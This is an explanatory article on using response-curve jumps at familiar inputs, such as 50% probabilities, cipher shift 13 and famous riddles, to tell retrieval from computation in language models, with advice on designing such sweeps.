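# Jumps in AI Behaviour at Familiar Inputs as Evidence of Retrieval Rather than Computation

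## What a jump at a familiar input is and why it could reveal retrieval

A large language model is a program that continues text. Developers first train it to predict the next word in a very large body of writing, which produces a base model. They then train it further to follow instructions and behave as an assistant, which produces a tuned model. People ask tuned models about sums, medicines and right and wrong, and a model can reach a good answer in two ways. It may work the answer out from the facts in the question, or it may reproduce a response that usually goes with similar-looking questions, whatever the facts are. A single answer rarely shows which of these happened, since both often produce the same words, but the answers to a series of nearly identical questions can give better evidence.

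In an invented example, a prompt describes a flood and offers two rescue plans. One saves 34 people for certain, and the other saves 90 with a stated probability and otherwise nobody. A tester runs the prompt a few hundred times at each whole percentage from 48% to 52%, changing nothing else. The model takes the gamble about nine times in ten at 48% and 49%, mostly takes the sure plan at 50%, and returns to the gamble at 51%. Nothing in the problem explains the switch at 50%. The gamble saves 43.2 people on average at 48% and 46.8 at 52%, well above 34 throughout, and anyone who finds it too risky at 50% should also find it too risky at 49%. However, 50% differs from the other values in how often it appears in print, in coin flips, textbook gambles and the phrase "fifty-fifty".

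A salient value is an input that is unusually common or well known, such as 50%. Its matched neighbours are nearby inputs that should call for nearly the same response, such as 49% and 51%. A sweep tests many values of one input while keeping the rest of the prompt fixed. The response curve plots how often the model gives a certain response at each value. A jump is a change in that curve at a salient value that is larger than expected from its matched neighbours.

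### Two routes to an answer

In template retrieval, a model produces a stored, stereotyped response because the input resembles a familiar one. The stored material is in the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts), not in a database. Under a computed policy, the model works out its response from the relevant features of the input, using the same procedure across the input's whole range.

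Computation and retrieval predict different curves. A procedure that uses only the probability and the numbers of people should treat similar inputs alike, unless it has a threshold between them. Even a bad procedure, such as one that is much too timid or favours whichever plan comes first, will produce a curve that runs smoothly past 50%. A stored response should appear at inputs that are common in the training text and give way to other responses as the inputs become rarer.

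Recent models sometimes produce the kind of curve expected from a computed policy. *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026) reports how often models chose a gamble over a sure amount. GPT-5.2 took the gamble in 99.2% of trials when its expected value (the average payoff over many plays) was higher than the sure amount, and in 2.6% when it was lower. In the 572 trials where the two were equal, it took the gamble 27.8% of the time. So even a model that follows a sensible rule behaves differently at the break-even point, and if a tester puts that point at 50%, the change will look like a jump at a familiar input. The flood prompt avoids this problem because its break-even point is 34/90, or about 38%.

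It also matters whether a jump is a spike or a step. A spike affects only the salient value, and the curve then returns to its course. After a step, the curve stays at its new level, as it would under a threshold rule. Spikes and steps describe how a model's response changes with its input, whereas heaping is the clustering of its numerical answers on round numbers. In the invented figures below, the first three rows give the percentage of runs in which a model takes a gamble at each stated probability. The last row gives the percentage of answers at each number when a tester asks for probability estimates.

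| Pattern | 48% | 49% | 50% | 51% | 52% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No jump | 90 | 90 | 91 | 91 | 92 |
| Spike | 90 | 91 | 35 | 91 | 92 |
| Step | 11 | 12 | 90 | 91 | 91 |
| Heaping (answers given) | 2 | 1 | 41 | 1 | 2 |

A spike fits retrieval best, because few sensible rules switch on at one value and off again at the next. Steps are harder to interpret. Yang and Zhang (2025), in *Failure to Mix*, asked models to answer "1" with a stated probability and "0" otherwise, and varied that probability from 0 to 1 with 100 calls at each value. All eight models showed a step at 50%. When the prompt asked for "1" 49% of the time, they answered "0" nearly every time. A model that always gives the likelier output would produce the same curve, so the result can be explained without a stored response, even though 50% is an especially salient number. At exactly 50%, where neither output is likelier,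 the models' preferences between words affected their answers. Gemini 2.5 Pro, for instance, favoured "sun" over "moon", but this preference disappeared when the probability moved one percentage point away from 50%.

Heaping is even weaker evidence about how a model treats its inputs, because a model could answer "50%" far too often when asked for estimates and still respond no differently to 49%, 50% and 51% in its prompts.

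### Familiar numbers, wordings and scenarios

People use some numbers far more often than others. In *Large-scale patterns of number use in spoken and written English*, Woodin, Winter and colleagues (2023) counted more than 1.7 million numbers in the British National Corpus, a collection of about 100 million words of British speech and writing. The number 100 occurs 14,819 times, while 99 occurs 881 times and 101 occurs 429 times. The gap is wider for larger numbers, with 6,975 occurrences of 1,000 and 54 of 1,001. Roundness explains much of this, but culture also matters. Recent years, for example, come up more than their size would predict. Although the corpus is not any model's training data, a model that learns from similar writing sees about thirty-five examples containing 100 for every one containing 101, so it has many more chances to learn a stereotyped continuation. These frequencies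 do affect performance. *Embers of Autoregression* (2023) found that models' accuracy at counting followed a number's frequency in web text more closely than its size, and found a similar effect with ciphers.

Later tuning also adds stock responses. Ansari (2026), in *3, 7, 14, 17, 42*, asked 15 pairs of base and tuned models for a random whole number and computed the probability of every possible answer. In all 15 pairs, the tuned model spread its answers less evenly. When choosing between 1 and 30, one base model in Google's Gemma family chose 17 slightly less often than chance, while its tuned counterpart chose it almost every time. Base models gave multiples of ten about as often as chance, but tuned models almost never did. A tuned model's habits at round numbers may therefore come from the tuning, and may even run against the frequencies in ordinary text.

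Some habits learned in tuning affect far more than a single number. In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) trained models to always favour the same side of a cultural disagreement, such as individualism against collectivism, in multiple-choice questions about everyday decisions. The models then favoured that side by default on new questions, including questions about work and family, two topics left out of the training. A stock response this broad would produce a flat curve in a sweep, because the model would give it at the salient value and at all the neighbouring values. The absence of a jump therefore does not show that a model is computing its answer.

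Numbers are the easiest salient inputs to study because they have neighbours on either side. Wordings can be salient too, as when a prompt repeats the standard phrasing of a textbook exercise. In *Language Model Behavior*, Chang and Bergen (2023) surveyed over 250 studies, mostly of models without assistant tuning, and reported that slight changes in word choice could turn a factual output into an unfactual one. They suggested that many such weaknesses come from models applying learned text patterns too widely or too narrowly. But a paraphrase is never exactly one unit away from the original, as a neighbouring number is, so the tester has to judge whether the two wordings mean the same thing.

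A scenario is salient when its story is famous in any wording. *The Riddle Riddle* (2026) gave nine models the first 40% of the words of well-known riddles and examined how they continued. All nine completed the one that begins "I speak without a mouth and hear without ears", but no model could complete some of the others. So a tester cannot assume that a model is familiar with a riddle just because it is old. The models that completed more riddles almost word for word also solved more of them in the ordinary way (a rank correlation of 0.88). The paper takes this as a sign of retrieval, but with only nine models, the stronger ones may simply do better at both. The standard trolley problem, in which a bystander can divert a runaway trolley from five people toward one, is salient in all three respects because it is a famous scenario with stock phrases and a fixed pair of numbers.

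### Reciting a text and filling in a template

Retrieval covers more than repeating a passage word for word. Prashanth, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Recite, Reconstruct, Recollect*, sorted the passages that Pythia, a family of openly available models, had memorised. They counted a passage as memorised if the model, given its first 32 tokens (words or pieces of words), produced the next 32 exactly. Their taxonomy has three categories:

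- Recitation is the reproduction of heavily duplicated text, with at least six duplicates in the training data. Software licences and liturgy are typical.
- Reconstruction is the filling-in of a predictable pattern, such as a numbered list of chapters. A model can reconstruct a passage that never appeared in its training data at all.
- Recollection covers whatever is left, memorised passages with few duplicates and no simple pattern. It made up 4.5% of memorised passages in the smallest model and 11.3% in the largest.

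The templates in this work were limited to sequences that repeat or count upward. A stock moral argument is much looser, but the distinction between reciting a text and filling in a template still applies. Given the trolley problem, a model might recite sentences from an encyclopaedia entry, or it might follow the usual outline, with a paragraph on consequences, a paragraph on duties and the usual verdict, and insert whatever numbers the prompt contains. There are also intermediate cases. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) describes models that concentrate probability on a set of near-copies that differ by a comma or a small change in syntax, and contrasts this with training data that survive only as broad patterns.

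Recitation and template-filling should look different in a sweep. Recitation depends on a close match, so a small change to the input should break it, leaving a narrow spike at the familiar input. A template has slots that fit 49% as well as 50%, so a model that fills in the same template for all nearby inputs can produce a smooth curve while ignoring the facts.

To catch that, a tester needs an altered twin, which is a copy of a famous problem with one relevant fact changed so that the famous answer no longer fits. *Recitation over Reasoning* (2025) assembled 215 pairs of simple problems and subtly altered variants, mostly at elementary-school level. The leading models of early 2025 often lost more than 60% of their accuracy on the variants and gave the original problem's solution. Those models are now old, but their failure is the clearest published example of template retrieval in the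 sense used here.

### How far the inference goes

A jump is evidence for retrieval to the degree that it is likelier under retrieval than under other causes. If R stands for retrieval and J for the jump that the tester observes, then

odds(R given J) = odds(R) × P(J given R) / P(J given not-R).

Suppose a tester starts with even odds that a model is retrieving, and guesses that a spike like the one in the flood prompt would turn up in 30% of models that retrieve and 3% of models that do not. The spike is then ten times as likely in a model that retrieves, so seeing it moves the odds to 10:1 in favour of retrieval. A model without any stored response would show the step that Yang and Zhang found almost as often as one that retrieves. If the guesses for that step are 30% and 25%, the odds move only to 6:5.

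Most of the difficulty lies in the denominator of that fraction, the probability of a jump without retrieval. Threshold rules, the looser meaning of round numbers in ordinary speech, and the way models split numerals into tokens can all produce jumps, so a good test is designed in advance to make these causes unlikely. The numerator, the probability of a jump with retrieval, also matters. If retrieval produces a visible spike only 30% of the time, a sweep without one is weak evidence against retrieval.

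Treating retrieval and computation as opposites is also a problem. Studdiford and Lupyan (2026), in *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, put everyday questions about cause and effect to 46 models and 142 people. Both groups did well when soup stood on a stove that someone then turned on, but badly when the soup stood on the table instead and so was likely to get colder. Studdiford and Lupyan caution that inconsistent answers do not by themselves prove pattern matching, because a general ability may exist but show only in some cases. Inside the models, they found neurons that respond to a problem's abstract structure and others that respond to its particular content. The content-sensitive neurons did more to make the models' answers resemble people's. People are inconsistent even about simple arithmetic. In earlier work by Lupyan, many of those who correctly called 798 an even number also judged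 it "less even" than 400.

It seems safer, then, to think of a scale from pure recitation to a procedure unaffected by familiarity. On that view, a jump at 50% is evidence that familiarity strongly influences the response at that point, but it doesn't show how much computation also takes place.

### Why it matters for values

Developers and regulators want to know how a model will act in new situations, but they mostly have to judge from its behaviour in situations already tested. Suppose a model recommends diverting the trolley. If it is weighing lives, the answer is some guide to how it would divide scarce ventilators between two hospital wards. If it is repeating the usual answer to trolley problems, it may have no method to apply to the wards, and a perfect score on famous dilemmas would not reveal this. The ventilator question is then a held-out scenario, a test situation unlike those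 used in training, and the model's behaviour there is hard to predict.

Philosophers who work on these tests have made much the same complaint. In *Discerning What Matters*, Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025) object that evaluations of models' moral abilities rely on prepackaged scenarios that already highlight the morally important features. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar likewise argue in *Beyond Verdicts* for moving away from curated scenarios. The philosopher Joshua May, who wrote a roadmap for such tests in *Nature* with researchers from Google DeepMind and several universities, distinguishes moral performance (producing appropriate outputs) from moral competence (producing them based on the morally relevant considerations). In an interview with UAB Reporter (2026), the University of Alabama at Birmingham's news service, he pointed out that models have already learned the moral test questions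 that experts have devised and the published commentary on the answers.

May and his co-authors want tests that vary many details of a scenario, both morally relevant and irrelevant. For example, a lie to one's spouse is easier to excuse if it protects a surprise party, but not if it is told on a Monday rather than a Tuesday. Changing 49% to 50% in the flood prompt is much more like changing the weekday, and a model that reverses its choice there is responding to something other than the expected number of people saved.

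## Ciphers, counting and altered riddles: tests where the right answer is known

Ciphers, sums and riddles have right answers, unlike the flood prompt, where a tester can see that a model reverses its choice at 50% but cannot mark either choice wrong. A jump on these tasks is therefore a sudden change in accuracy, and the wrong answers often contain clues about where they came from. Much of the evidence concerns models from 2023 to early 2025, and newer models have largely mastered some of the tasks, but the older results are still the clearest examples of how retrieval affects a response curve.

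### A cipher with 25 settings

A shift cipher replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places further along the alphabet. Decoding means counting the same number of places back. With a shift of 3, the coded word FDW becomes CAT, because F goes back to C, D to A, and W to T. Letters near the start of the alphabet wrap around to the end, so A becomes X. The instructions for the 25 possible shifts differ only in one number.

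*Embers of Autoregression* counted how often each cipher shift occurs in C4, a large collection of web text, and found that 1, 3 and 13 were the most common. A shift of 1 is the natural classroom example, Julius Caesar used 3, and web forums use 13 to hide spoilers and puzzle solutions. A shift of 13 is over 100 times as common as a shift of 12. So 13 is a salient value, and 12 and 14 are its matched neighbours.

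The study tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Claude 3, Llama 3 and Gemini 1.0 on all 25 shifts. Accuracy spiked at a shift of 13 for every model except Gemini 1.0, which could barely decode anything. GPT-4 scored 0.50 or above at shifts of 1, 3 and 13, and below 0.03 at the other 22. If its three good shifts had fallen at random, the chance of their matching the three most common shifts would have been about 1 in 2,300. Small shifts are also easier, but that doesn't explain GPT-4's good results at 1 and 3, because it failed at 2.

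The same study compared two simple formulas. The first converts Celsius to Fahrenheit by multiplying by 9/5 and adding 32. The second, which has no special use, multiplies by 7/5 and adds 31. For an input of 328 the answers are 622.4 and 490.2, and the arithmetic is equally hard. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3 did reasonably well on the first formula and poorly on the second. The inputs were whole numbers from 0 to 999, and people seldom convert a temperature of 847 degrees, so memorised pairs of temperatures probably explain only part of this success. The models seem to have learned a procedure that worked with one familiar pair of constants. The cipher result is similar, because GPT-4 could decode new sentences at a shift of 13, so it had stored something narrower than the general rule but much more useful than a list of answers.

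The models' accuracy also spiked when they counted the words in lists of 1 to 100 words, and was often highest at multiples of ten. This is weaker evidence than the cipher spike, because heaping alone could cause it. If a model can tell that a list has about thirty words and answers "30" whenever it is unsure, it will be right at 30 and wrong at 29 and 31, even though it treats all three lists alike. A tester can check for this by looking at the wrong answers. If lists of 29 and 31 words mostly get the answer "30", the spike comes from the model's preference for certain answers and is little evidence of how it handles the input.

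### Why frequency affects a task with one right answer

Every coded message has exactly one solution, so it is odd that the popularity of a cipher should matter at all. The explanation in *Embers of Autoregression* starts from the fact that a language model looks for the likeliest continuation of a text. By Bayes' rule,

P(output given input) is proportional to P(input given output) × P(output).

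The first factor on the right measures how well a candidate answer fits the coded message, and the second measures how common the candidate is as a piece of text, whatever the message. For a perfect decoder, the first factor is zero for every wrong answer, so the second makes no difference. But a trained network only estimates the first factor, and its estimates for wrong answers are rarely exactly zero. When several candidates remain possible, the more common ones have an advantage.

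In one test, GPT-4 decoded a sentence about names that were "chanted for security reasons", but wrote "changed" instead of "chanted". To see how this can happen, suppose (with invented numbers) that the model estimates from the coded letters alone that "chanted" is 18 times as likely as "changed", but "changed" is 100 times as common in such a sentence. Combining the two, the model would favour "changed" by 100 to 18. If it were better at the cipher and its estimate from the letters were 1,000 to 1, it would favour the correct word by 10 to 1. A model that has seen many examples of a particular shift should have sharper estimates for it, so the frequency of the task matters.

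If the argument is right, models should also do better when the right answer is a likely piece of text, even with the cipher held fixed, and they did. At a shift of 13, GPT-4 decoded 51% of messages correctly when the solution was an ordinary sentence and 13% when it was an improbable string of words. How common the input was had little effect on most tasks. The exception was a task in which the models had to give the birthdays of public figures. Nobody can work out a birthday from a name, so a model has to have seen it, and all five models did much better with common names.

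When a model can barely decode a message, its estimates of how well each candidate answer fits are nearly equal, so its answer depends on how common each text is. For one message with a shift of 10, GPT-4 produced the opening of "To be or not to be". This stored text appeared at a rare shift, where the model could not do the task, rather than at the famous one. Retrieval can therefore show up in the errors at the low points of an accuracy curve as well as in the high points, so testers should read those errors.

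### A spike on top of a working procedure

Claude 3 was a partial exception in the cipher sweep. It did well at some rare shifts, which suggests a more general method, but its accuracy still spiked at 13. Prabhakar, Griffiths and McCoy (2024) investigated this combination in *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought*. They asked GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3.1 405B to decode seven-letter strings one letter at a time, writing out each step before answering. GPT-4 scored zero at most shifts without written steps and averaged 32% with them.

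How accuracy varies with the shift should depend on the model's method. A model that applies the rule perfectly will score 100% at every shift, and one that relies on memory alone will succeed only at the common shifts. A model that applies the rule but sometimes slips will do worse the further it has to count. Since 25 places back is the same as one place forward, the shortest count for a shift of n is the smaller of n and 26 − n, which is largest at 13. For example, if a model counts each place correctly 98% of the time, it will decode a seven-letter word correctly in 57% of cases at a shift of 4, 18% at 12, 16% at 13 and 87% at 25. A model that makes occasional slips should therefore do worst at a shift of 13, where memory should help most.

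GPT-4's accuracy fell as the shift grew from 1 to 12 and recovered towards 25, as it should if the model was counting, but it also spiked at 13. A statistical model of the results showed separate effects for how common the shift was, how many places had to be counted and how common the answer was.

The written steps show where the advantage at 13 came from. Prabhakar and colleagues compared GPT-4's steps with its final answers for 100 likely words, such as "mariner", and 100 nonsense strings, such as "xcbrouw". The table adds up their counts.

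| Strings and shift | Steps right | Final answer right | Final answer right despite wrong steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likely words, shift of 4 | 26 | 53 | 34 |
| Likely words, shift of 13 | 16 | 70 | 55 |
| Nonsense strings, shift of 4 | 21 | 8 | 1 |
| Nonsense strings, shift of 13 | 16 | 26 | 19 |

GPT-4's written steps were worse at a shift of 13 than at 4, as expected from the longer count, but its final answers were better. Prabhakar and colleagues suggest that at 13 the model had two paths to an answer, one through its written steps and one directly from the coded word, and that the second could correct mistakes in the first. Nonsense strings such as "xcbrouw" are better evidence for this than likely words, because a model can repair a faulty decoding of a likely word by guessing a real word that looks similar. On 100 nonsense strings, GPT-4 recovered from wrong steps 19 times at a shift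 of 13 and only once at a shift of 4.

GPT-4 sometimes counted in the wrong direction, but this does not seem to explain the spike at 13. Direction makes no difference at that shift, because 13 places forward and 13 places back lead to the same letter. The written steps should therefore have been more accurate at 13, but they were less accurate than at 4. Counting the wrong way could not explain the original sweep either, because accuracy was close to zero at the neighbouring shifts, and choosing the wrong direction for half the messages would only have halved it.

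Two further experiments show how far GPT-4 was actually carrying out the procedure. It was almost perfect on an equivalent task that used numbers in place of letters, so it could do the arithmetic. But when Prabhakar and colleagues told it to go through the steps and write an asterisk for each letter, its accuracy fell to about what it was without steps, which shows that the computation depended on the written text. A test that allows only a short answer can therefore make a model look more dependent on retrieval than it is when it can write out its steps.

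A spike at a familiar input doesn't show that the model lacks a general procedure. The rest of GPT-4's curve shows that it could also count, although not very reliably, but a tester who looked only at shifts of 12, 13 and 14 might conclude that it had merely memorised one cipher.

### Ciphers on newer models

OpenAI's o1, released in preview in September 2024, was an early model trained to work through problems at length before answering. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, used it to repeat part of the earlier work. On ordinary sentences, o1 decoded a shift of 12 about as well as a shift of 13. The advantage of 13 reappeared when the solutions were less likely strings of words. Its accuracy on ciphers rose from 47% for unlikely solutions to 92% for likely ones.

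They also counted the tokens o1 used in its hidden reasoning. It used far more for a shift of 12 than for 13, even where accuracy was nearly the same. The clearest case was a task where o1 had to form a word from the first letters of a list of words, or from the second letters, which people rarely do. Accuracy was 100% for first letters and 99.9% for second letters, but second letters took many more tokens. Token counts can therefore reveal an effect of familiarity even when accuracy is too high to show one. They do not by themselves show retrieval, because a practised procedure may also be shorter.

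Later models left even less room for a spike. *Strategy-Induct* (Chen, Huang and Chen, 2026) reused the cipher task with likely words at all 25 shifts. When simply asked to reason step by step, Llama 3.1 405B scored 44.2% and GPT-4o 79.5%, while o3-mini, a reasoning model from early 2025, reached 98.4% at its highest effort setting. Instructions that spelled out a strategy helped most at the less common shifts, possibly because they prompted the models to wrap around the alphabet. There seems to be no published test of all 25 shifts on the leading models of late 2026. Such a test would probably find no spike on likely words, so a useful one would need nonsense strings, longer messages or a measure of effort.

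Models that can apply a cipher's rule can still produce likely text instead of the correct answer. In an example from *Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks* (2025), GPT-4o decoded "udnler coptzh" with a shift of 3 as "ranker zlmqwe". The second word is correct, but the first should be "rakibo". The model instead wrote a real English word that starts with the same two letters.

### Riddles without the trick

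Famous riddles have no neighbours one unit away, so testing them requires altered versions. *The Riddle Riddle* created 30 by removing the trick from well-known riddles. In one original, a cowboy rides into town on Sunday, stays one night and rides out on Sunday, which is possible because his horse is called Sunday. In the altered version he rides out on Monday, and the answer is simply that Monday is the next day.

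Nine models answered all 60 questions ten times each, with every question in a separate conversation. They had to give one definite answer and a one-sentence explanation. On average, they got 84.9% of the original riddles right and 50.7% of the twins. A group of 100 adults showed the opposite pattern, getting 50.5% of the riddles and 80.5% of the twins right. About nine in ten of the models' errors on the twins came from looking for a trick, for instance by answering that the horse was called Monday.

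| Solver | Riddles completed nearly word for word | Correct on riddles | Correct on twins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 43% | 97.7% | 34.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 43% | 96.0% | 86.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 30% | 86.0% | 43.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 10% | 74.8% | 57.4% |
| Adults | not tested | 50.5% | 80.5% |

The first column comes from the completion test described earlier, which left open whether stronger models are simply better at both recalling and solving riddles. A second analysis addresses this by comparing a model's recall of a particular riddle with its accuracy on that riddle and on its twin. An increase of one standard deviation in recall multiplied the odds of solving the original by 1.43 and the odds of solving the twin by 0.76. A model with a 50% chance of solving each would then have about a 59% chance on the original and a 43% chance on the twin. Greater ability should raise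 accuracy on both, whereas retrieving a stored answer should raise it on the original and lower it on the twin, as happened here.

However, a model that remembers a riddle's famous answer does not always give it when the facts change. Gemini 3.1 Pro completed as many riddles as Claude Opus 4.6 and still got 86% of the twins right. A tester who shows that a model remembers a problem has therefore shown only that retrieval is possible.

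The study has some weaknesses. Many of the twins still end by asking how the situation is possible, which suggests that there is a trick to find. People read the same wording and mostly ignored the suggestion, but each of them answered three riddles and three twins in one sitting and could notice that some questions were straightforward, whereas the models saw each question alone. Most importantly, all nine models ran with extended reasoning off, so the results describe quick answers, and the same models might do much better with time to work.

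### Simplified puzzles and disguised paradoxes

*Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (Malek, Ge and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 97 well-known logic puzzles and on trivial versions of them. GPT-4o solved 75.3% of the originals and 19.6% of the trivial versions. The reasoning models had smaller gaps. o1 solved 86.7% of the originals and 59.8% of the trivial versions, and the later o3 solved 87.6% and 74.2%.

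In one of the puzzles, an island has 13 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons. When two of different colours meet, both turn into the third colour. The task is to work out whether they can all end up the same colour. They cannot, because each meeting either leaves the difference between two colours unchanged or alters it by three. Two colours can therefore disappear together only if their starting numbers differ by a multiple of three, and the differences here are 2, 2 and 4. The trivial version has 15 purple chameleons instead of 13, so the purple and yellow ones can pair off, leaving every chameleon maroon.

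When o1 answered the trivial version, it argued from remainders after division by three, found no contradiction, and concluded that the answer was yes. It never mentioned pairing off. The answer was right, but the argument came from the original puzzle and didn't prove the answer. Malek and colleagues found material carried over from the original in 38 of o1's 97 solutions. Six of those 38 had correct final answers, so marking only the final answer would have missed them.

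A model might also fail an altered twin because it cannot solve the new problem. To check this, Malek and colleagues took 64 of the trivial puzzles and changed their settings while keeping the logic. The chameleons became football fans who switch to a third team whenever they meet a rival. Every model did better in the new setting. GPT-4o rose from 33% to 52%, o1 from 50% to 59%, and o3 from 75% to 80%. The resemblance to a famous puzzle therefore caused some of the failures. It may not explain the whole difference, because two of the tested models, o1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash, wrote the new versions, and their wording may have been clearer than the original even though the researchers checked it.

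In that experiment a new setting helped because the familiar one pointed to the wrong answer, so a new setting should lower performance when the familiar answer is still correct. Avena, Bet and Busoni (2026), in *How Reliable Are LLMs When It Comes to Playing Dice?*, tested this with famous probability paradoxes on eight pairs of recent models, each pairing a model that reasons step by step with one that doesn't. The models were almost perfect on the standard versions, except for Simpson's paradox. When the researchers told the same problems as different stories, performance fell by over 20% on average, and the models that did worst were ones without reasoning. The size of the drop is uncertain because some of the stronger models recognised the original problem despite the new story, and an unfamiliar story may also be harder to follow.

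One of their problems changes both the story and the answer. In the standard Monty Hall problem, a contestant picks one of three doors, hoping for a car. The host, who knows where the car is, opens another door to reveal a goat, and the contestant does better to switch. In the altered version, the doors hide a car, an ordinary sheep and a lost sheep whose owner will pay a fortune for it. The contestant wants the valuable sheep and would recognise it, but the host can't tell the two sheep apart. He chooses at random among the other doors that hide a sheep, and the one he opens reveals the ordinary sheep.

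The contestant should now stay. If the first door hides the valuable sheep, the host is certain to reveal the ordinary one. If it hides the car, he reveals the ordinary sheep half the time. If it hides the ordinary sheep, he cannot reveal it. The three cases were equally likely at the start, so their chances are now in the ratio 1 to ½ to 0, and the first door hides the valuable sheep with probability 2/3. Several models nevertheless advised switching, the famous answer to the standard problem. One problem cannot show how often models make this mistake, but this one is a very clean altered twin because the usual advice gives the contestant the worse odds.

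### Predicting where a jump will fall

The cipher results are convincing largely because the shifts were ranked from web text, independently of the models' scores, and the spikes matched that ranking. *Embers of Autoregression* found a finer match with Pig Latin, a children's code in which "frog" becomes "ogfray". Speakers disagree about words that begin with a vowel, so "and" can become "andway", "anday", "andyay" or "andhay". In another large text collection, the study found 68 uses of the "-way" ending, 46 of "-ay", 26 of "-yay" and 8 of "-hay". When models translated into Pig Latin, their accuracy broadly followed this order, even though the variants differ by only a letter or so, and only in some words.

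Jumps also occur between inputs that are not well known. In *Detecting generalization deficits in large language and reasoning models*, Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun and colleagues (2026) told models how many brothers and sisters a girl called Alice has, then asked how many sisters her brother has. The answer is the number of Alice's sisters plus Alice herself. GPT-4 was almost always right with one set of small numbers and almost always wrong with another, over 60 trials each. These swings mostly disappeared when the question was how many girls there were in total, which has the same answer, so the numbers themselves were not too hard for it. The result shows that the model's method is fragile, but it gives no particular reason to think that the model stored an answer for the successful numbers, since none of them is especially well known.

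A jump can occur at a salient value by accident. *List Counting Failures Are Not One Phenomenon* (2026) tested Qwen 2.5 32B on lists of 3 to 15 words and found that its accuracy fell sharply at odd lengths, in one case to zero. If a tester compared such a model's accuracy at ten words only with nine and eleven, the result would look like a spike at a round number. Adding eight and twelve would show that the model was better at even lengths generally. In the cipher task, Chen and colleagues noticed unusually erratic results at a shift of 10. In GPT-4o, this was mainly because the model often put the letters s and t in the wrong places in the alphabet, and had little to do with 10 being a round number.

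What counts as familiar also changes over time. Nezhurina and colleagues published the Alice question in May 2024. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released that June, answered it almost perfectly, even with the name Bob in place of Alice, but did badly on a closely related question, not yet public, that involved both Alice and Bob. The researchers suspect that the published question had reached the training data, but they could not inspect that data, and the time between publication and release was very short, so this is unproved. They did show that such training is enough to produce the pattern. The small open model Llama 3.1 8B at first got almost none of the Alice questions right. After extra training on examples of them, it was right nearly every time on most sets of numbers but still failed the related question.

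## How to design a sweep and measure a jump

To measure a jump in the flood prompt, a tester has to estimate what the response curve would look like if 50% were an ordinary number, then measure how far the model's responses depart from that curve. Most of the decisions that make this estimate believable come before the tester sends any prompts.

### Choosing the variable and the values

The tester should vary a number that can change in small steps while the rest of the prompt still makes sense, and for which they can write down beforehand the curve a sensible policy would give. In the flood prompt, a model that maximises expected lives would switch to the gamble at the break-even point of about 38%. A cautious model would switch later, perhaps at 45% or 55%, and an inconsistent one would switch gradually. A cautious model's curve could therefore be steep near 50% by coincidence. To check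 for this, the tester can run a second version of the prompt in which the gamble saves 60 people instead of 90. This moves the break-even point to about 57%, and a rise that depends on the numbers of lives should move too.

Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, shows why it helps to work out the expected curve. Moon gave twelve versions of small open models a question, a proposed answer, a stated probability from 20% to 95% that the answer was correct, and a scoring rule that made it worth answering only above a certain threshold. If the threshold rises from 50% to 90%, a model following the rule should change its decision at stated probabilities of 60%, 70%, 80% and 85%, but not at 20%, 40% or 95%. Moon's measure gives 1 to a model that does this and 0 to a model that ignores the threshold. A model whose answer rate rises gradually with the stated probability would score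 only about 0.22, even with its thresholds in the right places. The models averaged 0.037, which is low even by that more lenient standard.

The tester should choose the salient values from text frequencies before seeing any answers, because any noisy curve has a highest bump and it is easy to think of a reason afterwards why 64 or 72 is special. The tester should count the form that appears in the prompt, such as "50%" or "50 percent", because the bare number 50 also occurs in prices, ages and speed limits. One workable rule is to call a value salient if it is at least ten times as common as the values on either side. The tester should also plan for jumps in both directions, since tuned models can avoid common numbers, as in Ansari's study.

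Each salient value needs at least two matched neighbours on each side, so that a difference between odd and even numbers, like the one in the list-counting test, is not mistaken for a spike. Where possible, neighbours should also have the same number of digits as the salient value, which is easy for 50 but not for 100. Some neighbours are themselves familiar, such as 51%, the usual figure for a bare majority, and 99%, a stock way to express near certainty. For 50%, it therefore helps to include 48% and 52% as well as 49% and 51%.

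The last group is placebo values, ordinary values far from any salient one. The tester gives each placebo its own neighbours and analyses it exactly like a salient value. In the flood prompt, 43%, 57% and 63% would be reasonable choices, but 37% would not, because it is too close to the break-even point. If the placebos show jumps as often as the salient values do, the method is probably detecting ordinary unevenness in the curve.

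### Writing the prompts

A sweep with a single wording only shows how the model responds to that wording. The tester should write many paraphrases that keep the facts but vary the vocabulary and sentence order, and run each one at every value so that all values are compared on the same wordings.

Models may also favour the first option or a particular label. Half the prompts should therefore present the sure plan first, and the sure plan should be labelled A half the time and B the other half. If the question asks for yes or no, some versions should reverse it so that "no" means taking the gamble. The tester should also write the probabilities both in digits and in words. A jump that appears at "50%" but not at "fifty percent" may come more from how the model processes numerals than from the probability itself.

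Combining twenty paraphrases, two option orders, two label assignments and two number formats gives 160 prompts at each value, or 1,760 for a sweep of 11 values. The tester should send them in random order, each in a new conversation, so that a model update during the test doesn't affect only one part of the curve. The results for each version of the prompt are worth keeping, because an average can hide inconsistency between them.

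### Sampling answers or computing their probabilities

A tester can estimate how often a model gives a particular answer by asking the same question repeatedly and counting. This works with any model, including one that reasons at length before answering. If the model answers immediately and the tester can read its next-token probabilities, the tester can compute the rate exactly. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends this where feasible because it removes sampling noise. The rate can still vary with the wording of the question.

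The calculation is simple when the answer is a single letter. A number may take several tokens, so Ansari adds up the probabilities of its possible spellings:

P(n) = sum over spellings v of n: P(v₁ given prompt) × P(v₂ given prompt, v₁) × … × P(stop given prompt, v).

Here v₁, v₂ and so on are the tokens of one spelling. The last factor is the probability that the model stops after writing that spelling. Without it, the probability of "1" would include cases where the model goes on to write "15" or "17".

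Suppose a model that writes one digit per token begins its answer with "1" 60% of the time. It then stops in 5% of those cases, adds "5" in 25% and adds "7" in 70%, and always stops after a second digit. The probability of the answer 1 is 0.60 × 0.05, or 3%. The answer 15 has a probability of 15%, and 17 has 42%. A tester who looked only at the first token would wrongly give the answer 1 a probability of 60%.

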